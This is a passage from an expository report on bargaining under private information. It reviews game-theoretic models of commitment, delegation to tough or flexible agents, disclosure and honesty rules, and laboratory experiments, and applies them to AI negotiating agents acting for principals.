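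| | Owner's agent flexible | Owner's agent tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm's agent flexible** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| **Firm's agent tough** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

(The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published study.) This is another game of chicken. If the firm commits first and the owner sees it, the owner sends a flexible agent and accepts 0.2, and no value is lost. Schelling likewise argues that if anyone can make an absolutely binding offer, the first offer wins. But he adds that if the two sides bargain by letter, and an offer binds its author on signing, before the other side can know of it, both may sign incompatible offers and there is no sale.

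Principals that choose their agents without seeing each other's choice are in the same position. Suppose the owner sends a tough agent with probability p. The firm expects 0.8(1 − p) from a tough agent and 0.5(1 − p) + 0.2p from a flexible one. These are equal when 0.3(1 − p) = 0.2p, so p = 0.6. In the mixed equilibrium, each principal sends a tough agent 60% of the time. Two tough agents therefore meet in 36% of negotiations and always reach an impasse, so 36% of the surplus is lost. Each principal expects 0.32, compared with 0.5 if both always sent flexible agents.

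As in the last-turn game in the previous section, the loss depends heavily on how much the tough agents demand. If they each demanded 60%, they would waste only 4%. Nothing is lost in the equilibria where only one side is tough, but the two sides need a way to agree on which one gives in.

Principals may also be able to choose how tough to be. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), each side picks a level of toughness, and any increase raises the risk of a breakdown. The only equilibrium is an even split, so, as with sealed offers, the value lost to breakdowns can't be seen in the prices of completed deals.

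### Why rational principals take the risk

The table assumes that a tough agent can never back down. In 1982, Vincent Crawford analysed bargainers who try to commit to a demand without knowing whether the commitment will hold. In his model, as described in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011), both sides announce their demands at the same time. If the demands conflict, each side privately learns what backing down would cost it, then decides whether to do so. For example, a side that needs its board's approval to back down might find the board easy to reach, or impossible.

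In Dutta's simplified version, backing down is prohibitively costly with probability q and otherwise free. Suppose q is 40% and both sides were going to ask for half of the surplus. If the firm asks for 75% instead, there are four possibilities:

- Neither side can back down (16%), and the firm gets nothing.
- Only the owner can back down (24%), and the firm gets 75%.
- Only the firm can back down (24%), and it gets the 50% that the owner left it.
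- Both can back down (36%), and they split the difference, which gives the firm 62.5%.

The firm's average is 52.5%, so the greedier demand pays. The owner's average falls to 31.5%, and the remaining 16% of the surplus is lost. The owner has the same temptation, and in one equilibrium both sides ask for 70% and get 42% on average. (The percentages follow from Dutta's formulas.)

Dutta proves that when q, the probability that a commitment holds, is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. When commitments are more likely to hold, a greedy demand is more dangerous, and Crawford found that equilibria without impasse typically exist. But with q at 90%, Dutta's version also has an equilibrium in which both sides ask for 95%, and 81% of negotiations then fail.

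Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reached a bleaker result by making each attempt at commitment slightly costly. Suppose the two sides split the surplus equally if neither is committed, and the firm expects the owner to commit to half. The firm would get half anyway, so it saves the cost and doesn't commit. But if the firm isn't going to commit, the owner should commit to demanding everything. The firm then gets nothing if the owner's commitment holds, whatever the firm does, and if the owner's commitment fails, the firm does better if it has also committed to demanding everything. So both sides demand everything, and the negotiation fails whenever both commitments hold, which has probability q² if each holds with probability q. When q is 80%, 64% of negotiations fail and each side expects 18% of the surplus, before the cost of committing.

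Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes when commitments never fail. In two of them, one side gets everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. The first two are possible because a side that is certain to get nothing has no reason to bear the cost of committing. Even a small chance that the other side's commitment will fail can give that side a reason to commit, if the cost is low enough.

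Dutta objects that a side whose commitment fails in this model has to back down, whatever the other side does. A side that could choose whether to back down would rather hold firm if it expected the other to give way. Dutta also shows that the risk of impasse can disappear if backing down may have any cost between zero and prohibitive, and both sides observe the costs almost exactly. A greedy demand then also makes the other side less willing to concede. Suppose backing down would cost the firm 0.3. If the owner's demand leaves the firm 0.4, the firm gives way and keeps 0.1. If it leaves the firm only 0.2, the firm prefers an impasse. When both sides face the same cost, Dutta finds no equilibrium with disagreement. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) presents a later model, which predicts that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree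 immediately, though it also has equilibria with delay.

The theory's predictions therefore depend on what happens when a commitment is tested. According to *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), if the cost of backing down is certain and both sides know it, commitments typically affect only how they share the surplus. The same study found that people given the power to commit mostly chose an even split. If commitments wear off over time, the result is a war of attrition. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), the sides begin with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment has lapsed.

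The problem also depends on both sides having a veto. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, studied groups of three or more and found that delay increases with group size if everyone must consent. If a deal doesn't need everyone's consent, the inefficiency vanishes, because members compete to be included and a stubborn one risks being left out. Two agents bargaining over a machine don't face that risk, since any deal needs both of them.

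### What the other side can see

A flexible agent gives way to a tough one only if it can tell the other is tough. Suppose the firm's agent says "I'm not authorised to go above 84", and the owner's agent can't check this. A flexible agent could say the same thing, so the claim is cheap talk and may be a bluff.

If the owner's agent can make only one more demand, it can accept 84 and gain 4, or insist on 90. Insisting gains it 10 if the firm's agent is flexible, and nothing if the mandate is real. It should insist unless at least 60% of the agents that claim a mandate are telling the truth. If it insists and the mandate is real, the talks fail and the principals lose the whole surplus of 20. A hidden mandate therefore carries this risk but is no more persuasive than a bluff. Schelling calls a commitment that the other side can't see "a needless surrender of flexibility".

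Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that unobservable contracts with agents can't work as commitments if everyone knows that principal and agent have the same preferences and that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent. The other side can't react to a mandate it doesn't see, so the principal does best to give its agent the instructions it would follow if it were bargaining itself, and the other side expects it to do so.

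Katz adds that these conditions typically don't hold in practice. Terms that a principal adopts for ordinary reasons, such as motivating the agent or sharing risk, may then commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a firm might pay its human purchasing officer a bonus only for prices below 85, to reward effort. That officer would have little reason to agree to 90.

Showing the mandate to the other side isn't enough if the principal can change it secretly. If the owner refuses 84, the firm has reason to send its agent new instructions, because it would rather pay 90 than lose the machine. An owner that foresees this will refuse. Schelling noticed a similar weakness in the buyer's bet, since the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Still, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, found that publicly announced contracts can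 sometimes commit agents even when secret renegotiation is possible. Whether they do depends on how one agent's actions affect the other agent's best response and how they directly affect the other principal.

Public mandates that nobody can change could also prevent waste. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that when the contracts are common knowledge, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium of a game played through agents. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, gives an example in which a divorcing couple play a prisoner's dilemma through lawyers. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Each spouse does best to hire a flexible lawyer, whatever the other does, so the couple cooperate.

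The same idea helps less in the game of chicken. Suppose the firm's mandate is to split the surplus equally with any agent that has the same mandate, and otherwise to insist on 84. If both principals use this kind of mandate, each gets 0.5, and neither can gain by switching to a tough agent. But a firm that expects the owner to be tough anyway would rather send a flexible agent and take 0.2 than get nothing. Conditional mandates therefore make the even split an equilibrium without ruling out the others. (This application to the machine is an illustration.)

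### What is different about software agents

None of these models was built for language-model agents, so applying them here is inference. A principal may have to search for a tough lawyer and pay a high fee, but can make an AI agent tough by adding a sentence to its instructions or copying a template. Attempting commitment then takes little effort or money, but the problem remains, since Ellingsen and Miettinen find similar results when the cost of commitment is zero. Identical agents making the same choice is also a problem here, as it was earlier. If both principals always use the same template, and it is tough 60% of the time, then 60% of negotiations fail, compared with 36% if they chose independently.

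The instructions are also easy to rewrite, unlike those of a board that can't meet for months, and the other side usually can't see them. A platform could solve both problems by publishing each mandate and locking it until the negotiation ends. But if both principals lock in their mandates before either has seen the other's, they face Schelling's problem of the crossed letters again. Conditional mandates would be easier to implement in software than with lawyers. Kalai and colleagues discuss earlier work in which each player delegates to a computer program that reads the other's program before acting.

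A locked mandate might still fail if the other agent argues successfully that it doesn't apply. Schelling describes negotiators who free an opponent from a commitment this way. A language-model agent might accept such an argument even when its principal would not. Its commitment would then hold only some of the time, and Crawford found disagreement hardest to avoid under that condition.

The company that supplies the agent may be able to commit more credibly than the principal can. Schelling points out that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private citizen, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. A company whose agents conduct thousands of negotiations could similarly gain a reputation for never exceeding a mandate, if other agents can recognise its agents and learn how their past negotiations ended.

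A principal can also tell its agent to act more patient than the principal is. Suppose delay costs each principal 2% of the remaining gains per day, but the firm tells its agent to act as if the cost were 1%. In Rubinstein's model with rapid offers, the more patient side gets the larger share, so the firm would get two thirds of the surplus if the owner's agent knew about the instruction. If both principals gave this instruction and both agents knew it, the effects would cancel and the agents would split the surplus equally and immediately.

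They don't cancel in a war of attrition, where the agents actually wait. If both agents demand 60% and are as impatient as their principals, a fifth of the surplus is lost, as in the previous section. If both act only half as impatient, they hold out twice as long on average. The principals still lose 2% a day, so the loss rises to a third of the surplus.

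## Theory of whether principals would agree to honesty

Mutual bluffing leaves both principals worse off on average in the sealed-offer game, so they might agree to forbid it. Some writers, such as Albert Carr, see no need to. Carr argued in 1968 that business has the ethics of a game. In excerpts collected in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he compares most business bluffs to bluffs in poker, which are no reason to think badly of the player. On this view, everybody knows the rules, so a player who falls for a bluff has no grounds to complain.

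Poker only moves money between players, but two bluffing agents can lose a sale that both principals wanted, even if everyone knew that bluffing was allowed. People may also accept rules that allow bluffing because they have no alternative, and still prefer different rules.

In *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, Strudler (2023) defends these lies without appealing to consent, arguing that negotiators in a fair setting take on the risk that the other side will deceive them about its limit. Strudler adds that such lies can make agreement easier to reach because they carry information. When a seller claims it can't take less than 95, an experienced buyer may be able to tell roughly how low it will go. *Deception and Mutual Trust*, a reply to earlier work by Strudler, objects that these signals are usually noisy and compares them to inflated letters of recommendation. The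 theory of unverifiable claims mostly supports the objection, since listeners can work out the truth exactly only when they can predict the size of the exaggeration.

One way to test whether bluffing suits both sides is to ask which rules the principals would choose. Their answer depends on when they are asked.

### Before and after principals know their limits

A firm that writes a policy for next year's purchases chooses *ex ante*, before it knows what each item will be worth to it and what its limits will be. A firm about to buy a particular machine chooses at the *interim* stage, when it knows its own limit but not the seller's. The economists Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson defined in 1983 what makes a rule efficient at each stage. In *Analysis of two bargaining problems with incomplete information* (1985), Myerson refers to those criteria when he analyses the game used here, in which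 both limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Before learning their own valuations, both principals prefer full disclosure with trade at the midpoint, which gives each of them an average of 1/12 (0.083), compared with 9/128 (0.070) when both bluff in the linear equilibrium.

At the interim stage, some of them change their minds. Under honesty, a buyer with limit v finds a worthwhile deal with probability v. The average surplus in those deals is v/2 and the buyer gets half of it, so its expected gain is v²/4. Under bluffing, it trades only with sellers whose limits are at least 1/4 below its own, and its expected gain is (v − 1/4)²/2. The table gives both figures, along with a third rule explained below. (All the figures in this comparison are calculations from the model.)

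| Buyer's limit | Honesty, equal split | Both bluff | Honesty, bluffers' prices kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.281 | 0.297 |
| 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.167 |
| 0.6 | 0.090 | 0.061 | 0.077 |
| 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.011 | 0.027 |
| Average over all limits | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.083 |

The principals with the most to gain from trade prefer bluffing: buyers with limits above about 0.854 and sellers with limits below about 0.146. Under honesty, a buyer with a limit of 1 trades with every seller, but at an average price of 0.75, because the midpoint price rises with its own limit. When both sides bluff, this buyer loses the quarter of its deals that were worth least to it, but pays only 0.625 on average in the rest. It gets the lower price because sellers can't tell it apart from less eager buyers.

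About 27% of pairs include at least one principal that would object to honesty. But bluffing destroys mainly small deals, and most of those are between principals that wouldn't object. If the willing pairs adopted honesty and the rest kept bluffing as before, honesty would still recover about 65% of the value that bluffing destroys.

The ex ante argument also has a gap, because it assumes that each principal expects to draw its limits from the whole range. A hospital that always needs spare parts urgently knows in advance that it will usually be an eager buyer, so it may oppose honesty even as a general policy.

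### A division that every principal prefers

The objectors object to the equal split. Suppose the agents disclose their limits to a platform that can verify them. If bluffing agents would have reached a deal, the platform sets the price they would have agreed on. For the small deals that bluffing would have destroyed, it sets the price midway between the two limits.

Every principal then keeps what it would have gained from bluffing and also gets half of the surplus from the rescued deals. This extra gain averages 1/64, or about 0.016, for any buyer with a limit above 1/4, and is smaller but still positive for buyers with lower limits, so no principal has a reason to object at either stage.

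The platform could also spread the benefit of honesty evenly. Bluffing destroys 5/192 of surplus per pair, so each side could gain 5/384, or 0.013, more than it does from bluffing, whatever its limit. But a buyer with a limit near 0 almost never trades, so most of its share would have to come from sellers that sell it nothing. A principal that could still withdraw after the disclosure would refuse to pay. The version that keeps the bluffers' prices avoids this problem because the buyer pays only when it gets the machine.

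Both versions depend on knowing how the agents would have bluffed. The sealed-offer game has a great many equilibria, and each principal would have reason to argue for a favourable one as the baseline.

They also depend on verification. If the platform only asks for limits and sellers answer honestly, a buyer with a limit of 0.9 expects 0.227 from telling the truth under the rule that keeps the bluffers' prices, but 0.247 from claiming a limit of 0.8. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, no change to the prices can make honest reports worthwhile for both sides and still secure every deal.

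Without verification, there is no rule in this example that every buyer and seller would prefer to the linear equilibrium. Such a rule would have to yield more in total, and the linear equilibrium already achieves the second best.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose the equal split is the only version on offer, limits are verifiable, and either principal may refuse honesty and have its agent bluff instead. If only buyers with limits above 0.854 refuse, a seller's agent that sees a refusal knows the buyer's limit is above 0.854 and can hold out for a higher price. The table leaves out this effect because it assumes that a refusal doesn't change how the other side bargains.

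Peter Cramton and Thomas Palfrey analysed this problem in 1995. In their approach, the parties first vote on a proposed set of rules. If anyone objects, the parties play the old game, but with beliefs that take the objection into account. A principal deciding how to vote therefore has to compare the new rules with how the old game would go after an objection.

This makes a large difference in the uniform example. If a buyer with limit v could make the seller a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is about as strong a position as a buyer can have, its best offer would be v/2. The seller would accept with probability v/2, and the buyer would gain v/2 when that happened. Its expected gain would therefore be v²/4, the same as from honesty with an equal split. As long as sellers' limits stay hidden, no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can give a higher average gain to a group of buyers that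 sellers can identify. Buyers with high limits gain more than this when both sides bluff only because sellers mistake them for buyers with lower limits.

Refusing gives the disguise away. Taken together, the refusers could expect no more than honesty would have given them, so those who did worse than average would rather have joined. If they join, the remaining refusers have even higher limits on average, and the same argument applies to them. Carried to its end, it leaves nobody with a reason to refuse. (This is a calculation from the uniform model, not a result in Cramton and Palfrey's paper.)

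I would not expect the argument to work so cleanly in practice.

A firm may refuse to disclose its limits because they are trade secrets or because verification is expensive. If such refusals are common, a principal with a high limit can also refuse without revealing that its limit is high. When both sides must consent, universal refusal is also an equilibrium, because a principal that expects the other to refuse loses nothing by refusing too.

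Holmström and Myerson called a rule *durable* if parties who each know their own private information would never unanimously agree to replace it. A rule can be durable without being efficient, or the reverse. However, *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) notes that the two properties coincide in its setting, where the private information becomes verifiable by the time the parties carry out the deal. If limits were verifiable in this way, bluffing would probably not be durable, since the honest rule that keeps the bluffers' prices is better for everyone.

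### Banning lies or requiring disclosure

A ban on false statements requires less of principals than full disclosure, and those with secrets might find it easier to accept. The ban has no effect in the sealed-offer game, because the agents make no statements, but it may have a large effect if they can talk before making offers.

Suppose the owner of the used machine is known to accept 80, and the firm's limit is equally likely to be 88, 94 or 100. The price will be halfway between 80 and whatever the owner's agent expects the firm's limit to be. The firm's agent may stay silent but may not lie.

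If every firm stays silent, the owner's agent expects a limit of 94 and the price is 87. A firm with a limit of 88 does better by disclosing it and paying 84. Once those firms disclose, the agent can infer that a silent firm's limit is 94 or 100, and the price for silent firms rises to 88.5. A firm with a limit of 94 then does better by disclosing it and paying 87. Only firms with a limit of 100 stay silent, so the agent can infer their limit too, and they pay 90.

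Economists call this *unravelling*. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in which sellers know the quality of their goods. Truthful but vague claims don't prevent unravelling. A firm with a limit of 88 could truthfully say that it won't go above 95, but a sceptical listener would assume a limit of 94, the highest that fits the claim.

When unravelling is complete, a ban on lies has the same effect as full disclosure, so the principals that object to full disclosure would have the same reason to object to the ban.

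Several things can stop it:

- The other side has to know that the agent knows its principal's limit. A principal can tell its agent only that it may pay up to 84, and the agent's silence about the true limit then reveals nothing.
- Somebody has to enforce the ban. If the listener can't rely on that, a claimed limit of 88 is cheap talk again.
- Disclosure has to pay. If the owner's agent can make a final offer, it will respond to a disclosed limit of 88 by asking for 88, and the firm gains nothing by speaking.

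The last of these is a general problem in negotiation. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) explains that what a negotiator can credibly say depends partly on how the other side would use it. A full-disclosure regime that also fixes how to split the surplus limits that use, whereas a ban on lies doesn't.

### Traders with moral motives

Principals might not need a rule if their agents had some moral concern of their own. Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, studies traders who ask what would happen if the other side acted as they do. Each trader picks a strategy for both roles before learning whether it will be the buyer or the seller. It then maximises

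(1 − κ) × (its own expected gain) + κ × (its expected gain if the other trader used the same strategy),

where κ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about the moral question.

Even a tiny κ can rule out some failures. Selfish traders can get stuck in an equilibrium where nobody trades. A slightly moral trader also considers what would happen if both sides used its strategy, and in this equilibrium they would never trade. It can change its ask and its maximum price so that two traders using its strategy would trade. It loses nothing by doing this, since the other trader will still refuse, and it satisfies the moral part of its motive, so the no-trade outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

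Rivero-Wildemauwe finds the same effect when only the buyer knows its limit and every deal is worthwhile. Selfish traders can reach an efficient equilibrium, but also inefficient ones in which the seller's high price excludes buyers with low limits. With any Kantian motive (κ above zero), only efficient equilibria remain. Altruism, meaning direct concern for the other side's gain, has to be fairly strong to rule out the inefficient ones. When some trades would destroy value because the goods are poor, the Kantian motive must also be strong.

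These results don't cover the case where both traders' limits are hidden and the ranges of those limits overlap, for which Myerson and Satterthwaite found an unavoidable loss. A trader with κ = 1 would have no reason to shade its offers there either, since if both sides offer their true limits, they make every worthwhile deal. But it would do badly against a selfish opponent, for the same reason as any other honest agent, so its principal might well prefer a less scrupulous one.

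### Honest agents that still fail to agree

Honesty about limits doesn't guarantee a deal if the agents disagree about what the goods are worth. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that estimate the buyer's value from different data. The seller's agent must leave the buyer a share η of the value it estimates, mS. The buyer's agent must secure a share σ of its own estimate, mB. They can trade only if

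(1 − η) × mS ≤ (1 − σ) × mB.

Suppose both principals consider it fair for the buyer to keep 20% of the value. The seller's agent estimates that the machine is worth 110 to the buyer's firm and asks for 88. The buyer's agent estimates 100 and may pay at most 80. Neither agent has lied or even shaded its estimate, and both have applied the same rule, but there is no sale, even if the owner would have accepted 60.

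With identical rules, trade fails whenever the seller's estimate is higher than the buyer's. If either estimate is equally likely to be higher, half of the deals fail. A little generosity from the seller helps a lot. If the seller left the buyer 28% instead of 20%, it would ask for 79.2, and the deal would go through. Trade would then fail only when the seller's estimate was more than 11% above the buyer's.

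The agents could also share their evidence and settle on one estimate, so a disclosure rule would do more good if it covered the data behind each limit. *When Trade Produces Knowledge* (Xie, 2026) shows that better shared information can make a deal more or less likely. As disagreements shrink, the chance of a deal approaches certainty if the seller's rule leaves the buyer more than the buyer requires. If the rule leaves the buyer less, the chance approaches zero, because the agents' errors no longer happen to produce a trade. Agents that rely on the same biased data can also agree on a wrong value.

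A platform may be able to prove what a principal authorised its agent to do, or that the agent followed its stated pricing rule. But as Xie stresses, neither proves what the goods are worth to the principal, so these checks would not catch a principal that gave its agent a false price ceiling.

But even partial verification can change what principals tell their agents. Xie gives a numerical example in which a good is worth either 1 or 3 to the buyer. Without proof of how the seller sets its prices, the buyer's principal demands at least 25% of the estimated value, and the seller's agent charges whatever price earns the most. With proof that the seller's agent is following a restrained rule, the buyer's principal asks for only 5%, and the seller charges prices that every buyer accepts. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, before the cost of the proof, and Xie's inputs imply that the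 buyer's rises from 0.24 to 0.56. Xie chose the inputs to show that such a shift is possible, so we can infer little from them about how common it would be.

### Contracts that wait for the facts

When the disputed fact will come out later, the agents can agree on a price that depends on it, so neither has to believe the other now. The firm and the owner who disagree about the machine's value could set the price at 80% of what the machine saves the firm in its first year, if they can measure those savings.

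de Clippel and colleagues study this kind of contract. In their example, a laptop maker and a chip supplier bargain over the profit from a new laptop. Only the supplier knows whether it will have a new chip ready, and only the laptop maker knows whether its other components will be new. Each thinks the other's chance is 50%. The profit is $15 million if everything is new, $9 million if an old chip goes into a machine with new components, and $12 million if the components are old.

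A simple contract would give the supplier a third of the profit. But the supplier dislikes risk, and its payment would depend on the laptop maker's components. A better contract pays the supplier $3.5 million for an old chip and $4.5 million for a new one, whatever the components. Each side expects the same amount as under the simple contract, and the supplier no longer bears a risk it knows nothing about. It also gains nothing by claiming before signing that the new chip will be ready, because its payment depends on the chip it delivers.

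In their bargaining game, each side proposes a contract and then privately decides whether to be conciliatory or insist on its own terms. Insisting carries some risk that the talks fail. In some equilibria the two sides always agree, and as the risk from insisting shrinks, some of these equilibria come arbitrarily close to an efficient contract. Under mild conditions, that contract is of the kind just described. When both sides have private information, a much wider range of outcomes is usually possible, because each side can threaten to assume the worst about the other. In this game, a bargainer can protect itself from that threat by offering terms that the other side would accept whatever the facts turn out to be.

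The method works only for facts that both sides can eventually check. Chip generations, delivery dates and sales profits often qualify. The most a firm would have paid for a machine usually doesn't, because nothing after the sale has to reveal it.

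## Laboratory experiments with people

People may bluff more or less than the theory predicts, or they may miscalculate. In the laboratory, researchers assign each participant a limit and pay out the gains from any deal, so they know exactly how much surplus each pair could have secured and how much it lost.

### Sealed offers without talk

When limits are spread evenly over the same range, the linear equilibrium of the sealed-offer game secures 84% of the surplus. Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter's experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* came fairly close to this pattern. Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019) review this and later work in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* and conclude that the theory's main predictions hold surprisingly well when each side can make only one offer.

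People did somewhat worse in *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information* (Sopher and Sopher, 2012), where they secured 73% of the available surplus. The 18 participants played the game for 49 rounds, with a new partner and a new limit between 0 and 100 each round.

The participants lost more than the theory predicts, but it isn't clear whether this was because they shaded more. When a worthwhile deal existed, bids averaged 48.6 and asks 53.0, compared with about 53 and 47 in equilibrium, which suggests more shading. But the formulas that Sopher and Sopher fitted to the offers show less shading than in equilibrium, and offers that followed those formulas exactly would have secured over 90% of the surplus. These comparisons are calculated from their published figures. Their paper is a preliminary draft with one session for each version of the game,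 so a difference of a few points means little.

In *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players*, Possajennikov and Saran (2023) tested a game in which calculating bargainers could, in theory, secure every worthwhile deal. The seller's limit was either 10 or 70, and the buyer's was either 30 or 90. In the efficient equilibrium, a seller with a limit of 10 and a buyer with a limit of 30 both name 30, while a seller with a limit of 70 and a buyer with a limit of 90 both name 70. The only pair that fails to trade is a seller at 70 and a buyer at 30, who have nothing to gain from a deal.

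People didn't find this equilibrium. They made 85% of the deals worth 80 but only about half of those worth 20, so they secured roughly 73% of the surplus. The smaller deals failed more often, as in the theory for evenly spread limits.

Possajennikov and Saran also tested what happens when some traders are honest machines. They told about half of their 272 participants that each offer had a 25% chance of meeting a computer that always offered its true limit. Shading pays more against an honest opponent, so one might expect people to shade more. They found no clear sign of this. In the game just described, the computers raised the expected share of the surplus from about 73% to 83%, and all of the improvement came from the computers' own honesty. (The shares are calculated from the published trade rates.)

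This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to introduce honest agents one at a time. But the participants didn't know when they were facing a computer, didn't learn its limit or identity afterwards, and mostly repeated what had worked for them before. An AI agent that could recognise an honest opponent might exploit it much more effectively.

### Talking before the offers

In theory, talk can't take self-interested bargainers past 84% in the evenly spread case, but people who talk often do better.

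In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) let pairs communicate before they submitted sealed offers. Efficiency rose above the equilibrium level because pairs agreed on a single price that reflected both of their limits. The effect was especially strong when they talked face to face. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) reports that, in an earlier version of the study, written messages also often raised efficiency above Myerson and Satterthwaite's bound.

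Suppose the buyer's limit is 80 and the seller's is 60. In the linear equilibrium, the buyer bids 61.7, the seller asks 65, and they lose a surplus of 20. If they first tell each other their limits and agree that both will submit 70, the deal goes through and each gains 10. But the buyer could instead claim a limit of 70 and get a price of 65. The method therefore works only if people exaggerate less than their own interest would suggest. (The numbers are an illustration.)

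McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication. They found that communication helps people do better than theory predicts, which they attribute to disclosure and reciprocity, in which one side reveals something and the other responds in kind. Lundquist (2009), in *The Aversion to Lying*, points out that Radner and Schotter had also found that non-binding talk increases trade.

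Written chat doesn't always help, however. When Sopher and Sopher's participants could chat by computer after learning their limits, they secured only 70% of the surplus, slightly less than without any talk. The pairs that traded usually agreed on a single price, as in Valley and colleagues' experiment. But the average ask in worthwhile pairs rose to 60.6 and the average bid fell to 43.4, which suggests that pairs that failed to agree on a price made offers that were far apart. When people chatted *before* learning their limits, they secured 81%. They could discuss how they would bid, but they didn't yet have limits to lie about.

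Trust might explain why talk helps some pairs and not others. In *Trust and Truth* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2009), anonymous pairs played a prisoner's dilemma and then bargained over a price without knowing each other's limits. Communication made bargaining substantially more efficient when both had cooperated in the first game, but had no significant effect when one had defected. Cooperators lied more about their limits and bid more aggressively when their partner had defected.

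So the same people can be fairly honest with one partner and deceptive with another. An average rate of lying across all pairs would hide this. Most of these experiments matched strangers, which also matters because business partners usually have a history, good or bad.

### An optional rule of disclosure

Sopher and Sopher also tested something close to the full-disclosure rule from the previous section. Before each round, both traders chose whether to join a scheme in which they would report their limits and each receive half of the reported surplus. If either declined, they played the ordinary sealed-offer game. Under the scheme, buyers couldn't overstate their limits and sellers couldn't understate theirs. A buyer who understated their limit, or a seller who overstated theirs, didn't keep the hidden surplus, so lying could only reduce their profit.

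| When traders chose whether to join | Pairs that joined | Share of surplus secured |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme not available | – | 73% |
| Before learning their limits | 61% | 87% |
| After learning their limits | 55% | 82% |
| Before learning their limits, with chat | 56% | 90% |
| After learning their limits, with chat | 47% | 84% |

The scheme helped in every version, but far from everyone wanted it. Before they know their limits, both traders should prefer honesty to the linear equilibrium, so it is surprising that 39% of pairs didn't join even then. One reluctant trader is enough to keep a pair out. If traders chose independently, about 78% of them must have wanted to join for 61% of pairs to do so. The pairs that stayed out also did badly. If everyone in the scheme reported honestly, the other pairs must have secured only about two thirds of their surplus, which is less than people secured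 when the scheme wasn't available. (Both figures are calculations from the published results.)

Theory predicts that more traders will object after learning their limits, because the most eager ones gain from staying hidden. Participation fell by 6 percentage points without chat and 9 with it, but each version had only one session, which is too few to tell whether the timing caused the drop.

Some reluctance to reveal the truth may not be strategic. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* documents people who kept shading their offers even when this was a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another choice would have served them at least as well whatever the other side did. A principal might likewise, out of habit, tell its agent to bluff under rules that make bluffing pointless.

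### One hidden amount and a ten-second deadline

Camerer and colleagues studied bargaining in which both sides can make as many offers as they like. Two people had ten seconds to divide a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $6. The informed player knew the amount, and the other knew only that all six amounts were equally likely. Each moved a marker on a screen to show how much the uninformed player should get. If the markers matched and stayed put for 1.5 seconds, the players had a deal. Otherwise, both got nothing. They couldn't exchange words, so the informed player could bluff only through low offers. In the experiment, 110 people each played 120 rounds with changing partners.

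Some deals have to fail if the two sides want to split every amount equally. Suppose the amount is $6, so the uninformed player should get $3. The informed player could act as if it were $5 and pay only $2.50. To remove the gain from bluffing, offers of $2.50 must fail about one time in seven, because a six-in-seven chance of keeping $3.50 is worth $3, which is what the informed player would keep by being honest. Offers below $2.50 must fail more often.

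Camerer and colleagues derived two predictions. In the first, equality takes priority, and deals fail only as often as equal splits require. In the second, efficiency takes priority, so the uninformed player gets half of amounts up to $4 but only $2 of any larger amount.

| Amount to divide | Deals made | Predicted, equality first | Predicted, efficiency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 42% | 29% | 40% |
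| $2 | 48% | 43% | 60% |
| $3 | 54% | 57% | 80% |
| $4 | 69% | 71% | 100% |
| $5 | 73% | 86% | 100% |
| $6 | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of surplus lost | 32% | 24% | 10% |

As predicted, deals were more likely when there was more to gain. But people lost more than either equilibrium implies, mainly because they failed to agree on how to divide the larger amounts. (The shares in the last row are calculated from the deal rates.) The short deadline probably accounts for some of the loss. More than half of the deals came in the last two seconds, and pairs whose positions still differed at 8.5 seconds couldn't make a deal in time.

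The players lost about a third of the surplus, and they could have avoided the loss entirely. Both knew that at least $1 was available, so they could have agreed to pay the uninformed player $1 in every round. With failed deals included, uninformed players averaged about 98 cents per round and informed players averaged $1.39. The fixed payment would have raised those averages to $1.00 and $2.50, though the informed player would have received nothing in rounds where the amount was $1. This comparison is calculated from the published results.

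The players seem to have cared too much about equal shares to accept a flat payment. When $4 or less was available, equal splits were the most common outcome. With $5 or $6, 31% of deals gave the uninformed player $2 and 19% gave them exactly half. For each extra dollar the uninformed player demanded at the start, the chance of a deal was about 5 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the amount available.

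Many bargainers settle just before a known deadline, a pattern that Camerer and colleagues call the *deadline effect*. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker drew attention to it in 1988. It fits bargaining theory for cases where bargainers lose nothing by waiting until just before the deadline.

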